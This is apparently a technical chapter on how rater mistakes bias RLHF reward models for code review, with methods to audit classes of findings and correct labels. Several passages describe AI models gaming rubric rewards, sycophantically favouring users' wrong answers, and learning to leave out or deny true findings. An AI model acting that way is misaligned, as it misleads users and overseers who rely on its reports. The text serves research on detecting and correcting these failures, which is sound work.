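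In Litvak's study, the best AI reviewer caught 71 of 100 errors and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93, and the seven they missed were all deletions. One deletion removed a paper's statement that its authors had reported all their measures, and no reviewer mentioned that it was missing. This fits the expectation that omissions are harder to notice than false statements, but seven cases are few, and Litvak only spot-checked the planted errors and the automatic scoring. Detection also varied by type of error in *Cross-Context Review*, where an AI reviewer working in a fresh session caught 48% of factual errors but only 13% of errors that depended on context.

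Planted errors can't show how often a reviewer's other criticisms are correct. *To Err Is Human* (2025) therefore tested an AI checker for scientific papers in two ways. The checker found 60% of 90 planted mistakes, and researchers confirmed 263 of the 316 problems (83%) it reported in 60 other papers. It caught between 54% and 67% of each kind of planted mistake, but these rates are too close to rank reliably with so few mistakes of each kind.

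There is less recent evidence about people. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a test by Gertz and colleagues with 200 radiology reports that contained planted errors. Senior radiologists caught 89% of the errors, less senior radiologists 80%, and GPT-4 83%. The errors included misspellings and confusions of left and right, which a reader can often find from the text alone. These rates therefore don't show that the radiologists would notice when a report leaves out something visible on the scan.

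### The CriticGPT study

McAleese and colleagues had contractors insert bugs into programs to train and test CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that critiques other models' answers. Each contractor described their bug as if they had found it in a code review, then compared four critiques of the edited program, three by models and one based on their own description. The contractor rated whether each critique caught the bug, missed any other serious problem, or contained a nitpick or an invented bug, and also gave it an overall rating. The researchers trained a reward model on the overall ratings and used it to train CriticGPT.

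Knowing the bug made the raters more consistent. They agreed more about whether a critique mentioned that bug than about whether the critique was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. Critics trained only on unmodified programs did much worse in automatic tests. The researchers suspect this was because raters agreed less about critiques of those programs.

For comparison, contractors from the pool that produced ChatGPT's training data wrote critiques without help. They reported a median of five years of Python experience and took a median of about 50 minutes per critique. They could run the code, consult reference manuals and decline tasks, but declined only 4% of them.

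| Who wrote the critique | Inserted bugs caught | Nitpicks and invented bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors alone | Fewest | Fewest |
| ChatGPT | Many more than contractors | Most |
| CriticGPT | Many more than contractors | Fewer than ChatGPT, more than contractors |
| Contractors with CriticGPT | About as many as CriticGPT | Between contractors and CriticGPT |

On programs with inserted bugs, other contractors preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. On natural bugs, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. They also preferred CriticGPT's to ChatGPT's 63% of the time, which OpenAI attributes partly to fewer nitpicks and fewer invented problems.

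The contractors' low detection rate suggests that experience and enough time don't guarantee that a rater will find a bug. The researchers attribute the low rate mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, followed by gaps in their knowledge (such as unfamiliar Python libraries) and the difficulty of the bugs. CriticGPT had an advantage because it had trained on similar planted bugs, but ChatGPT hadn't, and it also caught many more than the contractors did. The screening rule put the models at a disadvantage because it favoured bugs that an AI critic sometimes missed.

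### When people start from a model's review

In the combined condition, contractors started with a form containing CriticGPT's comments. They often kept or deleted comments but less often added new ones. Their critiques were more comprehensive than those of contractors working alone, and contained fewer nitpicks and invented bugs than CriticGPT's.

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, found less benefit. They planted 48 problems in 12 small programs and analysed 72 reviews by 29 developers. Developers found a median of 50% of the planted problems, whether they worked alone or started from a GPT-4 review. GPT-4's reviews mentioned 42% of the problems on average, so developers added little to them. Developers who started from these reviews kept 89% of GPT-4's comments and mostly looked at the lines it had mentioned. They reported more minor problems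 than developers working alone, but no more of the serious ones.

This result probably differs from OpenAI's because the models' reviews differed in quality. Developers usually reported all the planted problems when Tufano and colleagues gave them a complete list and said that an AI had written it. CriticGPT caught many more bugs than contractors did, while GPT-4's reviews covered fewer of the problems than developers found alone. A critic that seldom mentions race conditions could make raters miss even more of them by drawing their attention elsewhere. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the automated review only after people have submitted their own comments.

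Better critiques also don't guarantee better preference labels. In another experiment, McAleese and colleagues showed contractors two solutions to a hard programming problem, only one of which passed its tests. The contractors had 20 minutes to choose the working solution and couldn't run the code. Critiques from an early version of the critic didn't help them significantly, though a stronger critic might have. Choosing between two solutions resembles ordinary RLHF rating more closely than writing a critique does. The researchers didn't test whether a model trained on the improved labels would write better code.

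### Catching more bugs and inventing more

McAleese and colleagues found that a critique with more claims was more likely to catch a given bug, but also more likely to contain a nitpick or an invented bug. They controlled this trade-off by generating 28 candidate critiques for each answer and choosing the one with the highest value of

reward-model score + bonus × number of quoted passages

A larger bonus favoured longer critiques, which caught more errors but made more false claims than short ones. Contractors working with CriticGPT made fewer false claims than the model alone did at any setting that caught as many errors. The researchers don't know which balance between catching errors and avoiding false claims would produce the best labels for RLHF.

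The right balance also differs between classes. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, weigh the benefit of a correct comment against the cost of checking it and the extra harm of a false alarm. If P is the probability that the comment is right, its expected value is

P × benefit − cost of checking − (1 − P) × harm of a false alarm

Suppose the effort of checking a comment counts as 5 units of harm, and a false alarm adds another 10. If catching a race condition prevents 100 units of harm, the warning is worth showing whenever it is more than about 14% likely to be right. A naming complaint that prevents 6 units has to be at least 94% likely to be right. A 50% threshold for all comments would therefore suppress many worthwhile warnings about race conditions. Trębacz and colleagues accepted somewhat more missed bugs from the code reviewer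 they deployed in exchange for fewer false alarms. For automatic checks during training, they prefer to catch as many mistakes as possible.

### A second look at "flawless" answers

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless". Most of these answers weren't code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of the "flawless" answers.

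The 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged, while the 6% covers "flawless" answers in general, so these figures don't show that critiques help people find four times as many errors. If the critic flagged 250 of 1,000 "flawless" answers, contractors who saw the critiques would downgrade 24% of those 250, or 60 answers. Contractors who took a second look at all 1,000 without critiques would downgrade 6%, which is also 60.

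The higher rate among flagged answers could mean that the critic flagged worse answers, that its critiques revealed problems people would have missed, or both. Some contractors may also have accepted problems that the critic invented. To separate these effects, researchers could randomly show or hide the critiques for the same flagged answers and check the disputed problems using tests or experts. The result suggests that the critic's flags are useful for choosing which old labels to recheck.

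### What the critic learned to leave out

With reinforcement-learning training alone, and no search through 28 candidates, CriticGPT wrote critiques of natural bugs that were more precise than ChatGPT's but less comprehensive. The researchers suggest this happened because training had made the critic more cautious, so it made fewer false claims but also missed more bugs, and because it was trained with less computing power than ChatGPT.

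CriticGPT was both more precise and more likely to catch natural bugs than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training, so training on critiques doesn't necessarily make a model miss more. The search also made up for some of the caution by producing longer critiques.

CriticGPT did relatively worse on natural bugs than on inserted ones, and the researchers report that it learned to leave out many types of error that were rarer among the inserted bugs. A model can therefore become less likely to mention some classes of findings while getting better at criticising code overall, a problem similar to the one in the worked example. Developers who train on planted errors should include every class they care about, and test some classes that weren't in the training data.

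This is weaker evidence that raters' misses teach a model to leave out findings. The contractors had a description of the inserted bug, and the likely cause was a shortage of examples rather than raters rejecting true findings. A direct test would train two models on the same programs, one with labels from raters who recognise race conditions and one with labels from raters who don't, and compare how often each model reports these bugs.

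## Testing the reward model and the trained model class by class

A reward model can do well on an accuracy test while ranking every race-condition report wrongly. Suppose a test has 1,000 preference pairs with reliable labels, and the correct ranking depends on a race condition in 20 of them, or 2%. Reward model A ranks 90% of the other pairs correctly and none of these 20, so its accuracy is 88.2%. Getting all 20 right would add only two points, which is about the test's margin of error. Reward model B ranks 88% of every class correctly and scores 88.0%, so a developer who compares the averages would choose A.

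A reward model can misjudge a class of findings even when its raters are good. Race conditions, for example, may be so rare in the training pairs that the model learns little about them. It may also learn to reward something that accompanies good answers, such as the jargon discussed in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. An auditor therefore needs a separate result for each class, first from the reward model and then from the trained model.

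### Matched pairs for true findings

The auditor can reuse the planted race conditions and their paired reviews, which should differ only in the sentence that reports the bug. Scoring both reviews with the reward model gives the reward gap for each program.

Deleting a sentence also shortens the review and may make it read less smoothly. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026), a method for detecting omissions in summaries, helps control for these effects by comparing the removal of the relevant passage with the removal of an unrelated one, and by rewording passages without changing their meaning. For the code reviews, the auditor can delete a different sentence of similar length and write the bug report in several ways. *RewardExplainer* (2026) adds a feature to the lower-scored output and removes it from the higher-scored one, then checks whether both scores move as expected. If adding the warning lowers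 one review's score and deleting it raises another's, a single awkward sentence is unlikely to be the cause.

The auditor should repeat the test on the clean copies of the programs, where the same warning is false. The table uses invented numbers to show what the results might look like.

| Sentence added to the review | Average gap when it is true | Average gap when it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Race condition | −0.32 | −0.40 |
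| Missing permission check | +1.10 | −0.60 |
| Exposed password | +0.90 | +0.80 |

Only the permission check has the right sign in both columns. The reward model lowers the score for warnings about race conditions whether or not they are true, and it raises the score for warnings about exposed passwords almost as much when no password is exposed as when one is. Testing only programs with planted bugs would not reveal the password problem, and training on this reward would produce many false alarms.

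An auditor should report the size of each gap as well as its sign, because a gap of −0.32 divides the odds of reporting by about 25 when β = 0.1. The share of pairs with a negative gap is also useful, since a few extreme scores can dominate an average. If the gap has a standard deviation of 1.5 across programs, 100 pairs give a margin of error of about 0.29, just enough to show that −0.32 is below zero. With 40 pairs, the margin is 0.46.

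Developers who use DPO have no separate reward model, but they can calculate an equivalent score from the trained policy. As *Reward Bias Substitution* explains, the score of an output is

β × ln( probability under the trained policy / probability under the starting policy )

The matched pairs then work as before.

### Red herrings and the order of findings

For a red herring, the auditor adds a harmless complaint about `tmp` or changes only the style of a review. The gap should be near zero or negative. *DynaCF* (2026) measures how much a preference depends on style by rewriting the preferred output in a plainer form with the same content, then recording how much its lead over the rejected output changes and whether the preference flips. Suppose a review with neat headings beats another by 0.5 but loses by 0.2 once the headings are removed. Its lead has fallen by 0.7 and the preference has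 flipped, so it won because of its headings.

To test how the reward model scores the order of findings, the auditor writes two reviews with the same comments, swapping only the positions of the race condition and the complaint about `tmp`. The review with the race condition first should score higher. As a control, the auditor also swaps two equally serious comments, because a reward model may favour whichever comment comes first or last, regardless of its content.

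### What SEAL measured

Matched pairs test features that the auditor already suspects. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) looked for features across a whole dataset, the 160,800 pairs in Anthropic's HH-RLHF. It compared two public reward models from OpenAssistant, one trained on three other datasets and the other on those plus HH-RLHF. GPT-4 Turbo labelled each output for 19 features. The data was meant to teach two of them, helpfulness and harmlessness. The other 17, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, were possible distractions.

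The first of their three measures, feature imprint, estimates how much each feature adds to the score when the prompt and the other labelled features stay the same:

score = prompt effect + sum of (imprint × 1 if the feature is present, 0 if not) + error

The imprint of harmlessness was −0.85 in the reward model not trained on HH-RLHF and +2.09 in the one trained on it, while the imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Training therefore moved the reward towards an intended quality, but eloquent answers still earned extra. An auditor could label classes of findings in the same way to choose which ones to test with matched pairs. However, the estimates depend on the AI's labels, and some labels changed when the researchers used a different model.

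The second measure, alignment resistance, is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the output that raters rejected above the one they chose. It was 43% for the reward model trained without HH-RLHF and 26% for the one trained on it. The 26% consists of the 18% of pairs that both reward models ranked against the raters' choice and another 8% that only the one trained on HH-RLHF did. Revel and colleagues calculated the 26% from all pairs, although their abstract could give the impression that it covers only pairs where an AI labeller disagreed with the raters.

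Alignment resistance is the share of pairs that a reward model ranks differently from the raters. It treats the raters' choice as correct, so it doesn't measure the reward model's error rate. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the raters on 86% of the pairs that both reward models ranked as the raters did, but on only 34% of those that both ranked the other way. Some of the resistance may therefore come from bad labels, though it could also come from a bias that the reward models share with GPT-4 Turbo. If raters wrongly reject most race-condition reports, a reward model with no resistance has learned to reject them too. An auditor should instead count how often the reward model disagrees with the reference labels in each class.

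The third measure, robustness, tests whether a change of tone alters the ranking. The researchers had a language model rewrite 1% of the pairs without changing their meaning, and the reward model's agreement with raters fell from 74% to 71%. Only changes in positive sentiment had a statistically significant effect. When rewriting made the chosen output less positive or the rejected one more positive, the odds of a new disagreement rose by 12–13%.

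### Removing a bias inside the reward model

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tried to remove biases from five finished reward models without retraining them. Just before a reward model produces a score, it represents the output as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers averaged these lists for answers with a feature, such as extra length, and for similar answers without it. The difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction p. They then removed that direction from every output:

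new h = h − α × (p · h) × p

Here p · h measures how far the output lies along the direction, and α sets how much of that component to remove, with α = 1 removing all of it.

The method reduced three biases. The first was related to answer length. An older reward model favoured long answers to mathematics questions, while several newer ones penalised them, sometimes enough to rank a short wrong answer above a long correct one. The second was a penalty for expressing uncertainty. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure", the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. The third was a preference for options in particular positions, which the method clearly reduced in three of the five reward models.

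The correction didn't work for agreement with the user. The researchers used only questions that a reward model could answer correctly without a hint, then added a user's wrong suggestion. The reward models favoured the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing the agreement direction couldn't reduce this without side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right. The researchers also classify sensitivity to the writing styles of particular language models as resistant to this kind of correction. The correlations between style and reward were weak on average (about 0.1) but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some models.

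Full removal can also delete useful information. In one reward model, the correlation between the preference for confident wording and whether the answer was correct fell from 0.35 to 0.13 after full removal of the confidence directions. In another, the same correction raised it from 0.18 to 0.39. Average accuracy on RewardBench2, a newer version of RewardBench, stayed between 69.3% and 70.1% after the main corrections. But the researchers' test for harm allowed a drop of up to five points, so it could miss the complete loss of a class that makes up 2% of the pairs.

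This method would only partly help with race conditions. If the score is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, fully removing the direction would change an average gap of −0.32 to 0 on the pairs used to find it. Training would no longer discourage the warning, but it wouldn't encourage it either. The reward model would also stop distinguishing true warnings from false ones along that direction.

### When a correction moves the bias

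Correcting one bias can make training exploit another. *Reward Bias Substitution* tested this by training a small Llama model with a penalty on length:

new reward = original reward − λ × number of tokens / 100

The table shows averages over four training runs for each value of λ. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam, and TriviaQA consists of factual questions that the model must answer in its own words.

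| | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Model's stated confidence on TriviaQA | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, and a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have judged it a success. But the model became less accurate on TriviaQA and slightly more confident, so the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 percentage points. Training without the penalty left accuracy and confidence close to their starting values, so the penalty is the likely cause. The researchers suspect that it discouraged hedging, which reward models already tend to score low, but they didn't test that explanation directly. The 95% interval for the lowest accuracy is also wide, from 29% to 52%.

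The paper's second experiment tested existing corrections with best-of-n selection, in which a model writes n outputs and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. One correction estimates the average score at each length and subtracts it. Across all prompts, this reduced the correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04 on average. But best-of-n selection compares only answers to the same prompt. Among 64 answers to each prompt in AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, the correlation became stronger in three of the four newer reward models. In one, it went from +0.09 to −0.23, so a mild preference for long answers became a stronger preference for short ones. On mathematics problems, the correlation became stronger in all four.

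Among the four newer reward models on AlpacaEval, the length correction lowered the quality of the selected answers in two, raised it in one and made no clear difference in the fourth. The projection method of Fein and colleagues did better in the same test. It brought the correlation closer to zero in all five reward models and improved the selected answers in four. Fein and Lamparth worked on both papers, so an independent comparison would be useful.

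*Reward Bias Substitution* also proves that a fixed set of outputs can't show whether a correction has worked. The proof changes only the starting policy and keeps the reward model, the correction and the test results the same. The correction improves the trained model with one starting policy, but with others it moves the bias to another feature or makes the model worse without moving the bias. This is because the features that training can exploit depend on which outputs the policy can produce, and a fixed test doesn't account for that. The paper recommends running the corrected reward model through best-of-n selection or a short training run with at least two starting policies, and measuring features that the correction didn't target. None of the 30 published methods it surveyed was reported with enough of this evidence.

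### Detection rates before and after training

The equivalent test for the code-review model is to have it review the same programs before and after training and measure the detection rate for each class. Best-of-n selection gives an earlier warning because it needs no training. Suppose half of the model's reviews report a race condition, those reviews score 0.32 lower on average, and scores within each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scored review then reports the bug about 42% of the time with four candidates, 36% with 16 and 32% with 64. The rate also falls under training at β = 0.1, but more steeply.

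Using the same programs for both models makes small changes easier to detect. If the trained model misses 15 race conditions that the starting model found and finds 5 that the starting model missed, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 4% of the time. The auditor should generate several reviews of each program, because the same model may report a bug in one review and leave it out of the next.

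*Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph* (Vosoughi, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) shows how uneven the results can be. The researchers trained a model to fill in a checklist of 12 findings from a chest X-ray. A second model received the checklist but not the image, and judged whether a sentence from a radiology report was true. The first model was rewarded when this judgment matched a label taken automatically from the report. For training and testing, the researchers paired X-rays whose labels differed in only one finding.

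The main measure is the Youden index, which adds the share of true sentences accepted to the share of false sentences rejected and subtracts 1. A model that ignores the image scores zero. Training raised the index by 12.6 percentage points on new patients under a simple rule-based check. On the development pairs, the model marked 40.4% of the findings that were present, up from 28.7%, but false marks also rose from 27.0% to 30.8%.

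These averages combine very different results across classes. After training, the model marked fluid around the lungs more often, including on images labeled as having none. It still almost never marked the rarest findings, and in two of three training runs it marked an enlarged heart on every image. The training method compares a group of 16 checklists for the same image, and the model learns nothing from the group if they all earn the same reward. Rewards differed in 42–48% of groups for fluid around the lungs and edema, but in only 2–4% for collapsed lungs, lung lesions and fractures. A class that the model hardly ever mentions can therefore stay unmentioned even if the labels are perfect. A second model ended up listing only one finding.

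The researchers also found that checking models handle omissions differently. When a checklist didn't mention a finding, one checking model accepted 1% of correct statements that the finding was absent, and another accepted 97%. Auditors should decide what an omission means before they compare two models. In the code-review test, a review that doesn't mention a planted race condition has missed it.

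General AI judges may also overlook omissions. *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark of omissions in medical advice, warns that automated judges could keep approving models that leave out more and more, and recommends scoring answers against a list of critical actions. A language model asked to write that list may leave items out. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), a model's lists of acceptable answers included only about half of the valid ones, and 2,157 of 2,400 lists left out at least one. Testing with planted bugs avoids the need for such a list, because the testers already know which bugs they planted.

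A higher detection rate isn't necessarily an improvement. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used three AI judges to compare a model before and after training on rubrics that mostly rewarded including particular content. The trained model won on completeness but lost on factual correctness and overall quality. The before-and-after test therefore needs clean programs too, to show whether the model finds more real bugs or just reports more.

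### Lost abilities and unreported findings

If the trained model stops reporting race conditions, it may no longer be able to recognise them, or it may still recognise them and leave them out. To tell these apart, the auditor asks directly about the class: "Can two simultaneous withdrawals overdraw this account? If so, give the order of steps." Both versions of the model answer this question for the programs with planted bugs and for the clean copies. The table gives three possible results for a model whose reporting rate fell from 50% to 4%.

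| Model | Reports the bug in an ordinary review | Says yes when asked, bug present | Says yes when asked, no bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 80% | 10% |
| After, finding left out | 4% | 78% | 11% |
| After, ability weakened | 4% | 30% | 12% |
| After, says yes to most questions | 4% | 80% | 75% |

In the second row, the model recognises race conditions about as well as before but rarely mentions them. In the third row, it has also become worse at answering. In the last row, the model agrees with almost any suggestion, which is visible only from the clean copies. Asking for the order of steps also gives a programmer something to test.

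Asking directly about a bug shows the model where to look, so a correct answer doesn't prove that it would find the bug unaided. The auditor can also try a less specific request, such as "List every possible defect, including ones you are unsure about". If the model then lists the race conditions, it was probably leaving them out because it treated them as unimportant or uncertain. If it reports them only when asked directly, it may have stopped searching for them. The auditor should make the same requests of the starting model, because language models leave valid items out of lists even when nobody has trained them to.

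A wrong answer to the direct question is weaker evidence, because training may have taught the model to deny race conditions as well as omit them. The auditor should therefore vary the wording and collect several answers. Repeating the ordinary review also helps. A model that reports the bug 4% of the time has an 87% chance of reporting it at least once in 50 reviews, and even one correct explanation shows that some of the ability remains.

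The auditor should also compare classes of bugs. If reports of every class have become rarer and false alarms have fallen too, the model has probably become more cautious in general, as OpenAI's CriticGPT did. If only reports of race conditions have disappeared, a negative reward gap for that class is a more likely explanation.

### Weighing findings by severity

A count of errors treats a missed race condition and a missed naming problem as equally bad. Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues (2026), in *CRIMSON*, address the same problem in AI-written chest X-ray reports. They give each abnormal finding a weight based on its consequences:

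- 1.0 if it is urgent
- 0.5 if it changes the patient's care but isn't urgent
- 0.25 if it has little effect but is worth recording
- 0 if it is harmless or expected

A finding's weight depends on the patient. Calcium in the aorta gets a weight of 0 for a 75-year-old but may get 0.5 for a 25-year-old. Similarly, a race condition could weigh less in a prototype than in a bank's live system.

When a report has more correct findings than false ones by weight, its score is

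(credit for correct findings − weight of false findings) / total weight of true findings

A correct finding adds its full weight to the score, or less if an important detail, such as the side of the body, is wrong. A perfect report scores 1, and one that wrongly describes the patient as normal scores 0. The score is negative when the false findings outweigh the correct ones.

Suppose a program has a race condition with a weight of 1 and three small problems with a weight of 0.25 each, for a total of 1.75.

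| Review | Findings reported | Findings missed | Severity-weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Three small problems | 1 | 0.43 |
| B | Race condition | 3 | 0.57 |

A looks better when we count errors, although A leaves out the only bug that can lose money. The weighted score puts B first. B's score would drop to 0.43 if it also reported one small problem that doesn't exist, so the weights still discourage false alarms.

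Baharoon and colleagues tested their metric on 30 sets of reports designed around difficult clinical judgements, such as whether missing an urgent finding is worse than inventing a harmless one. The metric ranked the reports in all 30 sets as three radiologists did, while the best of the other metrics matched them in 10. The same team designed the metric and the cases, which probably helped its result. On 50 separate cases, they compared the metric's error counts with six radiologists' counts of clinically significant errors. Adding severity weights improved the rank correlation for all four groups of reports, but only slightly (from 0.73 to 0.78 in one group), and the confidence intervals overlapped. The weights seem to matter most when reports differ in how serious their errors are.

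The formula ignores the order of findings, so a review that puts the race condition last, after three small problems, still scores 1. An auditor can use the same weights to score only the first comment. That comment covers 57% of the total weight if it reports the race condition and 14% if it is about `tmp`.

Even a severity-weighted average can hide failures on a rare class. If 20 of 1,000 programs contain a race condition like this one, a model that leaves out all 20 loses about 0.57 on each, but its overall average falls by only about 0.01. The auditor should therefore report the detection rate for race conditions separately.

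## Correcting the labels and the training

Once an audit has shown what raters miss, the developer can correct the labels, the training or both. More labels and better statistics can fix random mistakes, but fixing a systematic error requires information the raters didn't have, such as a specialist's judgement or a test result.

| Problem in the labels | What can correct it | What can't |
|---|---|---|
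| Misclicks and lapses of attention | More labels, a noise-robust loss | Reversing all the labels in a class |
| Some raters are less accurate than others | Weighting raters by what they catch in each class | Weighting raters by how often they agree |
| Most raters miss race conditions | Specialist labels, better evidence, automatic checks | More labels from the same raters |
| Raters reward complaints about `tmp` | Asking about defects separately, adding pairs in which the complaint loses | A majority vote |

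### A loss for random mistakes

A loss is the quantity that training minimises. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, designed one for labels that flip at random. They assume that every label has the same probability ε of naming the wrong output, and that ε is below one half:

robust loss = [ (1 − ε) × loss for the recorded label − ε × loss for the reversed label ] / (1 − 2ε)

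This is ordinary DPO when ε = 0, and its denominator is zero at ε = 0.5, where the labels contain no information. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts most real flip rates between 5% and 20%.

In the earlier example with a flip rate of 20%, review A wins 74 of 100 labels instead of 90. With ε = 0.2, the robust loss counts each label as 1.33 votes for the recorded choice and −0.33 votes for the other review. A ends up with 90 votes and B with 10, the same split as if no labels had flipped.

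The correction also magnifies sampling error. Chowdhury and colleagues prove a limit on how far the trained policy can fall short of the best one. The limit is proportional to 1 / (1 − 2ε) and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels. To keep the same limit as at ε = 0, a developer needs about 2.8 times as many labels at ε = 0.2 and 25 times as many at ε = 0.4.

### Why one flip rate fails for race conditions

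The robust loss makes the error in the worked example worse. Raters prefer the review that reports the race condition 42% of the time. Setting ε = 0.1 for the whole dataset changes this to 40% and the reward gap from −0.32 to −0.41. With ε = 0.2, the gap becomes −0.55. The formula corrects for flips that pull preferences towards 50%, so it moves every preference away from 50%. This preference should be above 50% but is already below it, so the correction moves it further in the wrong direction.

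If informed raters prefer the report 90% of the time, the race-condition labels look as though 60% of them had flipped. Setting ε = 0.6 for this class alone would recover the 90%. But that rate can't be estimated from the labels alone, and neither can the detection rate. The average flip rate across the dataset doesn't help either. If race conditions make up 1% of the pairs and the other labels flip 10% of the time, the average is 10.5%, far below the 60% for race conditions.

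*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reports a similar failure. The researchers flipped labels according to length, which created a bias towards shorter answers. When 20% or more of the labels were flipped, Dr. DPO, a method designed for noisy labels, did worse than ordinary DPO.

Some newer methods estimate a separate flip probability for each pair. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) predicts it from the lengths of the two outputs, how predictable their wording is, and how far apart the model scores them. If the estimate is above one half, training can reverse the label. In a test with a small model and 40% of labels flipped, this method ranked 70.8% of clean pairs correctly, compared with 51.9% for ordinary DPO and 47.7% for the robust loss. At lower flip rates, the robust loss had been slightly better than ordinary DPO.

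The researchers simulated these flips with a formula based on the same kinds of features, which gave their method a good chance of finding the pattern. Their proof that the flip estimates converge also assumes that the model already predicts the true preferences accurately. A developer could add a feature for mentions of race conditions, but the method would still need other evidence that raters had rejected the reports by mistake and not because they disliked them.

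### Weighting raters by what they catch

Planted errors can provide that outside information. In the earlier audit example, raters accept 30% of true warnings about race conditions and 10% of false ones. An acceptance therefore triples the odds that a warning is true, and a rejection multiplies them by 0.7 / 0.9, or about 0.78.

If two of five raters accept a warning, the majority vote labels it false. Combining the evidence gives

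3 × 3 × 0.78 × 0.78 × 0.78 ≈ 4.2

so the odds that the warning is true are about four times higher than before anyone rated it. If half of such warnings are true, this one has an 81% chance of being true. If only one in 20 is true, it has an 18% chance, which may be enough to justify sending it to a specialist.

Like Dawid and Skene's method, the calculation assumes that raters make mistakes independently, so it overstates the evidence if all five overlook the same lock in another file. The developer also needs separate rates for each class.

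### Solving back for the informed preference

A developer who knows the detection rate can also estimate what raters would prefer if they all recognised the bug. Rearranging the formula for the raters' overall preference P gives

p = ( P − (1 − d)(1 − q) ) / d

In the worked example, d is 0.2, q is 0.7 and P is 42%. The raters who don't recognise the bug contribute 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 to P, which leaves 0.18 for those who do. Dividing 0.18 by 0.2 gives p = 0.9, so the reward gap is +2.20 for informed raters, compared with −0.32 for all raters.

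Real data rarely give such a precise answer. With 400 pairs, the 95% margin of error on P is about 4.8 percentage points. Dividing by 0.2 multiplies that margin by five, so the interval for p runs from about 0.66 to above 1, which is impossible for a probability. The interval is much narrower when more raters recognise the bug.

| Detection rate | Observed preference | 95% interval for p with 400 pairs | Pairs needed for a margin of 0.05 |
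|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 42% | 0.66 to beyond 1 | About 9,400 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 0.80 to 1.00 | About 1,500 |
| 0.8 | 78% | 0.85 to 0.95 | About 410 |

If race conditions decide one pair in 100, a developer would have to collect 940,000 pairs to get the 9,400.

These intervals also treat d and q as exact. If q were 0.65 instead of 0.7, the same 42% would give a p of 0.7. If raters catch 20 of 100 planted bugs in an audit, d could be anywhere from 13% to 29%, which gives a p of 1.22 at the lower limit and 0.71 at the upper. PU-DPO, the correction for findings missing from old reports, also depends on knowing how common each finding is.

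Specialists can measure p more directly. With a detection rate of 0.9, 100 specialist labels give a margin of about 0.08 and cost $900 at $9 each. Ordinary raters at $1.30 a label would need to label about 3,650 pairs for the same margin, which would cost about $4,750. If specialists charge $50 a label, the two options cost about the same, but the specialists' labels are still correct more often.

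The arithmetic is therefore enough when most raters recognise the finding, an audit has measured d and q well, and the developer needs only the average for a class. The developer can use it to calculate how much informed raters value a true warning, but not to identify which warnings are true. When d is low, or when the developer needs correct labels for individual pairs, someone has to either help the raters recognise more findings or replace their labels.

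### Lowering the weight of biased choices

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, used an AI judge to find choices that probably reflect a cognitive bias. An example is the conjunction fallacy, in which people think that a woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. The reward model then treats these choices as less reliable:

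P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w × gap))

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − D)))

D is the judge's estimate of the probability that the rater's choice is biased. When D rises above the threshold θ, the reliability w falls towards zero, and k controls how sharply. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, w is 0.95 for a choice with D = 0.2 and 0.05 for one with D = 0.8. (The researchers call the reliability β, but it is unrelated to the β that limits how far a policy drifts.)

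They tested the method on problems with a correct answer and a tempting biased one. They simulated raters who chose the biased answer three times out of four, trained a reward model on these labels, and then trained a language model with reinforcement learning. On the larger dataset, the model chose the correct answer 42.4% of the time before training. Ordinary training reduced this to about 1.7%, while training with adjusted reliability raised it to 67.6%. The simulated raters still chose correctly a quarter of the time, so the drop to 1.7% is direct evidence that training can amplify a systematic error.

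The gain in accuracy depended on how reliably the judge could identify each type of bias. For the 21 types that it identified more than 85% of the time, accuracy was over 80 percentage points higher than with ordinary training. For the four that it identified less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most one point. The researchers also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to reverse the judge's scores where it tended to pick the wrong answer, so the method needs some reference labels.

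In the code example, suppose the judge halves w for labels that favour the review without the race condition and leaves the others at 1. The reward gap then changes from −0.32 to about +0.47. If the judge can only identify race conditions as difficult and halves w for every label in the class, the gap becomes −0.65, because the reward model treats the labels as unreliable signs of a stronger preference. Horter and colleagues therefore base D on the answer the rater chose. The judge itself has to detect the race condition. The researchers tested their method on well-known reasoning problems with simulated raters, not on real raters' mistakes about technical facts.

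### Relabelling the affected class

If a judge can't recognise race conditions, specialists can relabel the pairs that depend on them, including pairs with false warnings. The developer can then retrain the reward model on the corrected labels and repeat the class-by-class tests, since correcting a bias can shift it to another feature.

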